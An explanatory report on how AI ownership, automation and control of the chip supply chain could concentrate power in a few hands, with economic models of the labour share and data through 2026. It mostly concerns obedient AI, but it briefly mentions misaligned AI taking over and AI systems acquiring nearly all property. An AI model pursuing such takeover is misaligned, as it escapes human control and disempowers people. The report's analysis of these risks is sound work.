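# How Ownership of AI, Access to Human Enhancement and Control of Information Could Concentrate Power

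## What the claim says and what its terms mean

AI-driven concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence lets a small number of people gain economic and political power that the majority cannot take back. The argument for it is that these people could control the machines that do most of the work, get early access to biological enhancement, and control what other people know. The subject is part of AI governance, but people were asking who gains when machines replace workers and how wealth becomes political power before AI existed. The argument assumes that AI systems do what their controllers want, so any danger comes from people and institutions.

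In a hypothetical country, ten firms own machines that do nearly all the work. The machines grow the food, write the software, drive the trucks and, under contract to the government, guard the borders. The citizens still vote every four years, but they may have little labor or military service left to withhold.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) says that people kept a stake in their institutions in the past because others needed their labour, their spending, their military service and their cooperation in governing. In the ten-firm country, a strike stops nothing because hardly anyone works. A boycott costs the firms little if the citizens' only spending money comes from a tax on the firms. Soldiers cannot refuse to fire when machines hold the weapons, and officials cannot delay work that they no longer do. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the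 balance of power in the age of AI, lists the checks that people hold over a state: voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion, and jury nullification, in which jurors acquit even if the law requires a conviction. Several of these work by making the government's work slower or more expensive, and they lose much of their effect once machines do that work.

If citizens have nothing to withhold, their position depends on the goodwill of the people who control the machines, or on those people's habit of respecting election results. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how elections might continue while governments lose their financial reason to serve voters, because revenue would come from AI companies instead of healthy, productive workers. Voters would not necessarily lose power, though, because a parliament that still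 commands the police could tax the ten firms at 90 per cent or nationalise them. Much of the disagreement about AI and power is about whether votes remain effective when voters have nothing else to withhold.

### Power and its sources

Stead and Hobbs adapt their definition of power from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Power, then, is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist, and an actor can have it without using it.

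Weber distinguished power from a narrower notion, *Herrschaft* or "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A ruler normally needs a staff to command a large number of people. One of Weber's examples is a Bedouin chief who needs followers to force contributions from the caravans that pass his stronghold. Followers can desert, so a ruler has to keep at least some people content. Large undertakings of all kinds have also depended on people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Machines that did the followers' work would remove this dependence, and with it a check on power that existed without anyone designing it.

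In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power slightly differently, as the ability to make other people act in ways they would not have acted if left alone. In ordinary politics, his definition and Weber's apply to much the same people. They would differ under full automation, a state in which machines can do every kind of work that people are paid for. An owner of such machines could dam a valley over the protests of everyone living in it without persuading or ordering anyone to do the work. Weber's definition fits that owner better than Mann's does.

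Mann's larger contribution is to sort power by the kind of organisation that generates it. Economic power comes from organising the extraction, transformation, distribution and consumption of natural resources. Ideological power draws on the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is the regulation of a territory by a state. Mann separates these last two, though many theorists treat the army as part of the state. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, by Domhoff, gives Mann's reasons: the earliest states had little military capability, most states in history did not control every armed force on their territory, and generals can overthrow governments. Likewise, someone in the ten-firm country could win the election without commanding the machines at the border. Control of information falls mostly under ideological power,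 although Mann had religions and political creeds in mind. Stead and Hobbs prefer the word "epistemic" for control over facts and knowledge.

Mann concludes that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society, which suggests that owning all the machines would not be enough to rule. But he also concludes that each kind of power can turn into any of the others, which Domhoff compares to energy changing form in physics. The owners of the machines could therefore use their ownership to gain other kinds of power.

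Mann also distinguishes distributive power, which some people exercise over others, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. Collective power grew enormously between 1900 and 2010, as the world's population rose from 1.6 billion to almost 7 billion and the average lifespan doubled. AI could bring another such gain in collective power while shifting distributive power to a few people.

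### Ownership, control and access

The means of production are everything other than human work that goes into producing goods and services. In this report, they are mainly chips, data centres, energy, AI models and robots. Ownership is the right to the income from these things, control is the right to decide what is done with them, and access is the ability to use them. Ribot and Peluso (2003), in *A Theory of Access*, define access more broadly as the ability to derive benefits from things, and contrast it with property, the right to benefit from them. The same contrast between ability and right applies to the narrower definition used here, since a start-up may have the legal right to run a large model but lack the chips to run it.

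Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how far ownership and control can be separated. The company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders will hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters but no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Public investors buy ordinary shares, which give them an economic stake and, all together, no more than the other 49.9 per cent of that vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. A trust with no economic stake elects most of the board. The founders also own more than 240 million ordinary shares each, but their majority vote does not depend on those shares. A customer who pays to use Claude has access but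 neither ownership nor control.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes a related distinction between the size of capital pools and the concentration of power to direct them, and argues that AI could increase both. If every citizen held shares in the ten firms through a pension fund, ownership would be widespread, but ten boards would still decide what the machines did.

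National income divides into a labour share, which workers receive, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. How automation changes this split is a question for economics. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open weights widen access only for people who can also get compute.

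### Inequality, monopoly and takeover

Power is concentrated when a few people hold most of it and the rest can do little to resist them. 80,000 Hours describes the extreme case as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of it, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

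Inequality concerns how much each person has. Economists often measure it with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the ten firms paid every citizen the same generous allowance and their directors lived modestly, the Gini coefficient for spending would be near 0, but the directors would still decide everything.

Surveys do not always separate the concentration of power from the unfair distribution of benefits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, one of which combined "power centralization" with unfair distribution. The experts who rated that risk gave it, on average, an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and 11 per cent if they take pragmatic measures. Of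 all the experts, 23.5 per cent placed it among their three greatest concerns. These figures are for the combined risk, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that most people lose power for good.

An ordinary monopoly is narrower than a concentration of power. A sole seller can dictate the terms of exchange for one product, but Weber did not call this authority, even where a big bank forces other banks into a cartel. It becomes authority once the bank can issue orders that the others will obey whatever the orders contain. Weber added that the change is gradual, with many steps between mere indebtedness and debt slavery. The ten firms would have moved some way toward authority if they were the only source of everything people needed. An ordinary monopolist's customers can go without its product,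 and the state that governs the monopolist does not depend on it.

Takeover by misaligned AI, in which systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and humans lose control of them, is a separate danger. The claim here concerns systems that work as intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes misuse in the same way, with the user supplying the harmful objective and the AI changing what that user can accomplish. Assuming that AI is obedient slightly favors the claim, because unreliable AI would hold back an ambitious person as well as endanger everyone else. 80,000 Hours observes that people who seek power may hesitate to use AI that could act against them.

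### Extreme concentration and two hard cases

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political, military or epistemic power. That actor or group must use the power to disempower a majority of people. Finally, the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

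The definition's wording is inconsistent on the middle part. The full definition requires power *sufficient* to severely disempower a majority, whereas the list of components requires the actor to *use* it. A firm might control the only frontier model and sell access to everyone at cost, with no complaints from customers. If disempowerment requires use, the firm has not yet disempowered anyone. But if sufficient power is enough, it may already qualify, provided that hospitals, ministries and rival businesses could not function without the model, because the firm could cut any of them off tomorrow. The capacity reading is better because it agrees with Weber's definition of power as what an actor could do, and it directs attention to whether customers have an alternative. A low price is evidence of the firm's present intentions but says very little about its position. If a competitor or a state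 could replace the model within a year, the firm has a strong market position but does not meet the third part of the definition.

A very rich class might have no political influence. If a few thousand families received most of the country's income from machines, but an elected government taxed and regulated them and could expropriate them, inequality would be extreme without power being extremely concentrated. Mann, as Domhoff reports, similarly calls the most powerful economic class a "ruling" class only if it has monopolised other sources of power as well. But it is hard to say what would keep the families from gaining political influence, since they could finance parties, buy newspapers and hire away the tax inspectors. Unless something blocks each of those routes, the case describes an early stage in the concentration of power, and how long it would last is uncertain.

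### The argument in six premises

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Machines can replace most human labour.
2. A few people control those machines.
3. Economic control becomes political power.
4. Control of information adds to that power.
5. Unequal access to biological enhancement adds to it as well.
6. Nothing undoes the result.

The argument needs premises 1, 2, 3 and 6. If machines cannot replace most labour, people can still bargain by withholding their work. If control of the machines is widely spread, the public can use its capital to bargain, as it once used its labour. If economic control does not become political power, the result is a rich class without political influence. And if something does undo the result, the majority suffers only for a time.

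Premises 4 and 5 strengthen the argument, but it stands without them. Control of information could help the wealthy win political battles and make it harder for everyone else to see what is going on and organise against it. Enhancement, such as through embryo selection (using genetic predictions to choose which embryo from fertility treatment to implant), could give the children of the powerful an inherited advantage as well as a purchased one.

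Because the argument has four necessary steps, someone can find each step likely and the conclusion unlikely. To take arbitrary figures, if each step has a 70 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four hold is 24 per cent. If the two optional premises, on control of information and access to enhancement, raised the figures for premises 3 and 6 to 80 per cent each, the chance that all four hold would rise to about 31 per cent.

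The situation that Premise 2 describes can change without anyone plotting to change it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a toy model in which an economy's size at time *t* is exp(*t*ⁿ). If one group is 0.1 units of time ahead of the rest and *n* = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, it always stays about 1.1 times as large. If *n* = 2, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the leading group is about 1.2 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 7.5 times as large at *t* = 10. Both groups follow the same curve, so the leader's advantage comes entirely from its early start. Real growth may not take this form.

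Refuting premise 3 would not rule out concentrated power either. 80,000 Hours names three routes to it: economic forces, interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate, and seizure of institutions with the help of AI. Someone who commanded an automated army, for example, could take over a government without first getting rich.

Finally, suppose the first five premises are all true. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment; one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The people in charge might be benevolent, or might share enough of the proceeds that most people live better than the very rich do today. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but does not find it persuasive. Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define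 it, can coexist with material comfort. But it requires that realistic means of restoring people's influence be gone for good, so dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

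## When machines can replace labour, who earns the income

The argument's first premise is that machines can replace most human labour. Whether they can is an engineering question, and what would then happen to people's incomes is an economic one. For two centuries, economists have disagreed about the effect on incomes. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but by 1821 he had changed his mind (Krugman, *Technology, Capital and Skills*, 2026). For most of the time since, his earlier view has looked better, because wages rose as machines multiplied. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would end this pattern.

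Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, assume that full automation will come sooner or later. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 per cent chance by 2058. The researchers answered in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The economic argument also requires less than the survey asked about, because it is enough for each kind of work to have a machine-made alternative that customers consider a fairly close substitute. The argument could hold even if people went on watching human athletes, for example.

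### Why more machines have meant higher wages

Suppose a delivery firm employs ten drivers. It can make good use of ten vans, but an eleventh would mostly sit idle. If every delivery firm keeps buying vans, vans become cheap to rent and drivers become hard to find, so each van earns less and each driver earns more. If the vans drive themselves, the eleventh is as useful as the tenth as long as there are enough parcels to deliver, and buying it does not raise drivers' pay.

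The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless shocks such as wars or strong redistribution interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, they say, accumulation corrected itself because, as the rich built up more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose.

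Several kinds of evidence suggest that labour was the bottleneck in production. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would be an odd priority if labour were not limiting production. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could already multiply without more workers, each technical advance should have raised the growth rate permanently.

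### The elasticity of substitution in numbers

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. The economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in his reply to Trammell and Patel, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. Most estimates for real economies are well below 1.

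A standard formula shows why the number 1 matters:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and *a* is the weight of capital in production. The exponent *r* sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is 1/(1 − r). If firms pay for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output, capital's share of income is aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r).

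If *a* is 0.35 and units are chosen so that capital, labour and output all start at 1, the capital share starts at 35 per cent whatever the elasticity. If capital per worker then rises 100-fold, labour's term in the formula stays at 0.65, but capital's term depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, so capital's term shrinks from 0.35 to 0.0035 and the capital share falls to about 0.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, so capital's term grows to 3.5 and the capital share rises to about 84 per cent.

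The table gives the results for four elasticities. These numbers, and those derived from them below, illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

| Elasticity | Output (start = 1) | Capital share | Wage (start = 1) | Yearly return on capital, before depreciation | Output lost if all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 0.008% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 35% | 5.0 | 1.8% | 100% |
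| 2 | 17.2 | 84% | 4.2 | 14.5% | 29% |
| Infinite | 35.7 | 98% | 1.0 | 35% | 2% |

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. At an elasticity of 2, workers receive only 16 per cent of income, but their wages have risen about fourfold because total output is 17 times as large. They can buy more than workers at an elasticity of 0.5, who receive nearly all of a much smaller total.

Workers can lose bargaining power even as their pay rises. With an elasticity of 1 or less, nothing gets made without workers, however many machines there are. At an elasticity of 2, a general strike would stop 88 per cent of output at the start but only 29 per cent after the 100-fold rise in machines, even though workers would by then be four times richer.

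The bottom row of the table describes perfect substitutes, where machines can replace people in every task at a fixed ratio. Wages no longer rise as capital accumulates, and the owners lose about 2 per cent of output in a general strike. In this case the cost of a machine also limits what a person can earn. Suppose a machine that does a clerk's whole job costs $30,000, loses 20 per cent of its value each year, uses $800 of electricity a year and must earn its owner a 4 per cent annual return. The machine costs $8,000 a year, and no employer will pay a clerk more than that once such machines are plentiful. If the purchase price halves, the limit falls to $4,400.

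In the formula for perfect substitutes, the wage stays the same, and labour's share of income approaches zero only because the number of machines grows. Albrecht writes that labour becomes worthless in this case, but it takes a falling cost of machines to make labour nearly worthless. People could still find jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage might not pay for food and housing.

### Who would receive the capital income

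If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth, which is far more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If every household held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100 per cent. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

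Richer and poorer households hold different mixtures of assets. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy. Company shares are a more direct claim on automated production. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and inequality within each group makes the true figure higher.

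Large fortunes also tend to earn more per dollar. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments had higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, and attributed this to their ability to hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If two fortunes start equal and one grows at 7 per cent a year while the other grows at 5 per cent, the first will be twice as large after about 37 years and more than six times as large after a century. At present, new entrepreneurs and their early employees interrupt this widening of the gap by capturing part of the growth. Trammell and Patel expect that interruption to end once machines owned by others take over the entrepreneurs' role.

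Access to the fastest-growing firms has already narrowed. Private companies, whose shares are not traded on a stock exchange, held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel trace the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a firm that explains them in public may reveal them to competitors. A large investor can pay for a private inspection that a small saver cannot afford. The trend could reverse if AI makes such inspections cheap or makes it easier to pool small savings. Shareholders in public companies also have some indirect exposure already, because those companies own stakes in private ones. Trammell and Patel acknowledge both points but doubt that the difference in returns will disappear.

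Their argument also applies to inequality between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and know-how could quickly make their many workers more productive. If machines do not need workers, investors have no reason to build factories where workers are plentiful. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. Oil and minerals could help some countries, and the Gulf states' energy is already attracting data centres. But natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

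The size of these effects depends on how close capital's share of income comes to 100 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, wages would still offset much of the inequality in wealth, and people who own no shares could sell their labour.

### Albrecht's reply on growth and depreciation

Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute capital for labour and that capital's share of income would then rise, but he denies that it must rise to 100 per cent. Unless capital and labour are perfect substitutes, the share reaches 100 per cent only if capital keeps growing relative to labour without limit. Investors add to the capital stock only while the return covers depreciation, which is the value that machines lose each year, plus the reward that savers require for postponing consumption. The return would therefore have to exceed that sum however much capital had already accumulated.

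In the worked example at an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital is 0.1225 + 0.2275/√K, where K is capital per worker relative to its starting level. The return starts at 35 per cent and falls as capital accumulates, but never drops below about 12 per cent. If savers require a 4 per cent return and depreciation is 5 per cent, investment has to earn 9 per cent. The return always exceeds that, so capital grows without limit. If depreciation is 20 per cent, investment has to earn 24 per cent, and capital per worker stops growing at 3.7 times its starting level, with capital's share of income at about 51 per cent.

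That stopping point matters for power as well as income, because a general strike in the example would still halt about three quarters of production with a capital share of 51 per cent. Albrecht thinks a country could spend a long time in this intermediate state, even if it eventually reached the extreme one, and that ordinary policies such as training and wage subsidies would still work in the meantime.

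Depreciation of 20 per cent or more a year is realistic for computing equipment. Albrecht considers 30 per cent plausible for the most advanced AI hardware, chiefly because new chips make the previous year's obsolete, and Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for graphics processors. With 30 per cent depreciation and savers who need a 3 per cent return, capital's share of income in the example stops rising at only 37 per cent. Albrecht sees a conflict in the case for limitless growth, because the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also makes each machine lose its value quickly.

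The conflict is weaker than it looks, because obsolescence comes from better or cheaper replacements. Suppose a server costs $100 and wears out by 5 per cent a year, and an equally powerful one will cost $75 next year. Its owner needs about $34 of income this year: $4 to compensate for waiting, $5 for wear and $25 for lost resale value. But next year's buyer pays $75 for the same capacity and, if prices keep falling at that rate, needs only $25.50. After four years the required income is below $11, less than the $12.25 that $100 worth of the original capital always earns in the example. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too. Rapid depreciation can therefore delay the accumulation of machines, but it limits accumulation permanently only if the machines also wear out quickly.

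The example favours Trammell and Patel's argument in a different respect, because it starts with capital worth one year's output, whereas a rich country's capital is worth several years' output. If the starting stock were worth three years' output, every return would be a third as high, and the lowest would be about 4 per cent. Growth would then stop at a capital share of about 45 per cent, even with depreciation of only 5 per cent. For capital to grow without limit, a dollar's worth of machines would have to become more than twice as productive. AI may well achieve that, but an elasticity above 1 does not guarantee it.

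The extreme outcome would also take a long time to arrive at ordinary rates of growth. For the labour share to fall to 1 per cent at an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to rise about 34,000-fold, which takes more than two centuries at 5 per cent a year. Wages would by then be 65 times their starting level. It would take about 40 years if capital grew by 30 per cent a year, as it might if robots built most of the new robots.

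### Land, energy and human service

Machines need land, energy and materials, and Albrecht notes that a shortage of any of these would bring back diminishing returns. In the delivery example, the roads would eventually have no room for more self-driving vans. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources account for such a small share of income now that the shortage is probably far off. They expect that share to rise toward 100 per cent, though, if people ever fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

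A shortage of land or energy would limit the income of machine owners, but the lost income would go to whoever owned the land and energy, not to workers. Most homeowners would gain little, because a house's value lies mainly in the building and its closeness to other people. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Scarcity could even leave workers worse off, since they need land and energy for food and heating and would have to outbid data centre operators.

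Labour keeps a large share of income only if human labour is the scarce input. If customers insist on human nurses, teachers, cooks and musicians, the labour share cannot fall below the share of spending that goes to those workers, and it could even rise. Trammell and Patel say that if some important goods still require people, demand for labour will soar and AI's share of total spending will eventually level off. Economists call this the Baumol effect, which helps explain why a haircut costs more in a rich country than in a poor one, although the barber works no faster.

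If output grew 17-fold, as in the example at an elasticity of 2, and people spent a tenth of it on services provided by humans, workers would together earn about 2.6 times what they earned at the start, even if machines did everything else. How much people will want to spend this way is unknown, and Albrecht lists it among the questions he cannot answer. Such jobs would also give workers less bargaining power than their pay suggests. A strike by nurses would cause real suffering, but a strike by musicians and waiters would not stop the machines that grow food or build weapons. Patel similarly says he does not see why sports and restaurants would hold back growth in an economy of enormous machines.

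### The assumption that property survives

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's premises lead to extreme inequality, but he finds those premises implausible. In *Dos Capital* (2026), he says they assume, without stating it, that humans remain the main owners of capital, that humans can still control what happens to it, and that the law respects private property indefinitely and at any scale. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it.

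Even if machines obey people, and the separate danger of misaligned AI taking the capital for itself is avoided, property is not necessarily safe. Shares are worth something because courts and police enforce ownership, and once machines do the enforcing, the people who command them can decide whose shares count. If those people are elected officials, Mowshowitz expects very heavy redistribution. Everyone else's income would depend on the choices of a small group if that group commanded the machines instead.

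Trammell and Patel predict that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs. Insecure property makes that forecast less reliable, because a passive investor with a large share portfolio could lose it to a government, or to a founder with better connections to the army. This insecurity is a weaker objection to the claim that power would become concentrated, since it does not by itself give anything to people who own nothing.

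Mowshowitz also points out that keeping everyone comfortable would cost little. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a tax of about 4 per cent of output could replace everything that workers earned at the start. He would happily accept a world in which other people own galaxies if his own life were long and prosperous. But he says of support for people without capital that "once those people have no leverage it is charity".

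### What has happened to the labour share so far

John Maynard Keynes called the long stability of the US labour share "a bit of a miracle". The Bureau of Labor Statistics series for nonfarm business begins in 1947, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts the share at roughly 60 to 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century. The highest reading was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

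The share has since fallen in two main stages. It dropped sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, levelled off for a decade after the financial crisis, and began to fall again after the pandemic. Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026) reports that it stood at 55.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and declined in every quarter of the following year. The bureau first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8 per cent, its lowest level. The latest figure is 53.0 per cent for the third quarter, which ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also describes as the lowest since 1947. That can be right only if the bureau has revised the second-quarter figure upward.

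A broader measure gives similar results. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970. On current course, 2026 as a whole will be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, compared with an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic.

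Part of the decline in labour's share of income comes from the way statisticians classify income. Many law firms and hedge funds pass their profits directly to their partners, and the Commerce Department counts that money as profit even when it is pay for the partners' work. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr accepts that measurement explains some of the fall but still sees a clear downward trend after adjusting for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

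Economists disagree about the cause of the rest of the decline. In *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, Brent Neiman blames technology more than monopoly. He and his colleagues found falling labour shares in most of the countries they examined, including Germany, Japan, China and India, and the fall was generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest. In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, Garga and Olivei (2026) find that technology also played some role across industries in the most recent US decline. They find less evidence for a rise in market power on its own, but technology may have strengthened some firms' market power.

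Neiman's explanation is hard to reconcile with Trammell and Patel's history. If capital has been a poor substitute for labour, cheaper and more plentiful machines should have raised the labour share, but it fell. One way to reconcile the two is that automation changes the weight *a* in the formula as well as the amount of capital. When software takes over a clerk's task, *a* rises. At the starting point, an increase in *a* from 0.35 to 0.47 raises the capital share by the same amount whatever the elasticity. The labour share can therefore fall task by task, long before machines can do everything, so its decline does not show that the elasticity has passed 1.

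Workers' share of US income began falling more than two decades ago, so AI cannot have started the decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the recent gains in US productivity also came before AI. AI may have contributed to the steep fall in workers' share over the past two years in ways that do not show up as lost jobs. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that computer science graduates may still find work but at lower salaries than they expected, because AI can do some of the tasks for which employers used to pay well. Income has also shifted toward companies with few employees. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.

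In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), Paul Krugman describes another way AI could reduce labour's share of income. Spending on data centres is displacing investment in housing, factories and most other things, and a data centre employs very few people for the capital it uses. Demand for labour is therefore lower than it would otherwise be, even if no AI system replaces anyone. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The effect would weaken if investment in data centres slowed. It is evidence that AI can reduce labour's share of income, but only weak evidence on whether AI can do most people's work.

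Direct evidence that AI is replacing workers is still limited. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, July 2026) reports little sign of job losses across the whole economy, although AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. It also describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the quality of their work by 18 per cent. The people who had done worst without AI improved the most. AI made workers more valuable in that experiment, but the result depended on having a person to use it.

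In November Barr said that much would depend on competition among AI companies. If competition continues, Reuters quotes him as saying, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", and small businesses could use it to grow and hire. If a handful of companies win, he expects more of the gains to go to their owners and labour's share of income to keep falling.

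## Who owns and who controls the production of AI

Who controls the production of AI will partly determine whether it becomes the cheap commodity Barr hopes for. The argument's second premise is that a few people control production. Producing AI takes a chain of industries, some with a dozen competing companies and others with only one.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these industries on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage market share and adds up the results. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. The last column of the table shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

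| Stage of production | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
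| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |

Public debate mostly concerns the last row, which is the least concentrated. In the upper rows, the main danger is that a supplier stops selling. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would add only 0.9 per cent to that cost, but a chipmaker that needs gallium cannot make chips without it. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. AI chip production kept growing, but most of it is in Taiwan, which the ban did not cover.

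### From chipmaking machines to data centres

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML also has about 83 per cent of the wider lithography (chip-printing) market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. One current EUV model costs roughly $180 million. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 and expects demand for its equipment to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

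A chipmaker without EUV machines can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation on older ones, but this takes up to 34 printing steps instead of nine. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, has made such chips for Huawei this way. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, calls the likelihood of a major Chinese competitor "pretty low" in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). He has a commercial reason to say so, but he also concedes that further restrictions would give China more reason to build its own machines. Governments have much of the control over who can buy ASML's machines. Export rules already keep the most advanced ones out of China, and a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would restrict more models, according to IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026).

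Most chip companies design chips and pay another firm to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 75 per cent of this contract business in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65 per cent in the spring of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6 per cent and SMIC 5 per cent. These figures include simple chips for cars and appliances. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share at 92 per cent for the most advanced processors.

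Money is one barrier to entry. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Its gross margin of 66 per cent would ordinarily attract competitors, but Samsung, which has the money and ASML's newest machines, has lost share because too many of its most advanced chips are defective. TSMC could refuse to supply a customer, and a blockade of Taiwan could cut off supply to nearly all of them.

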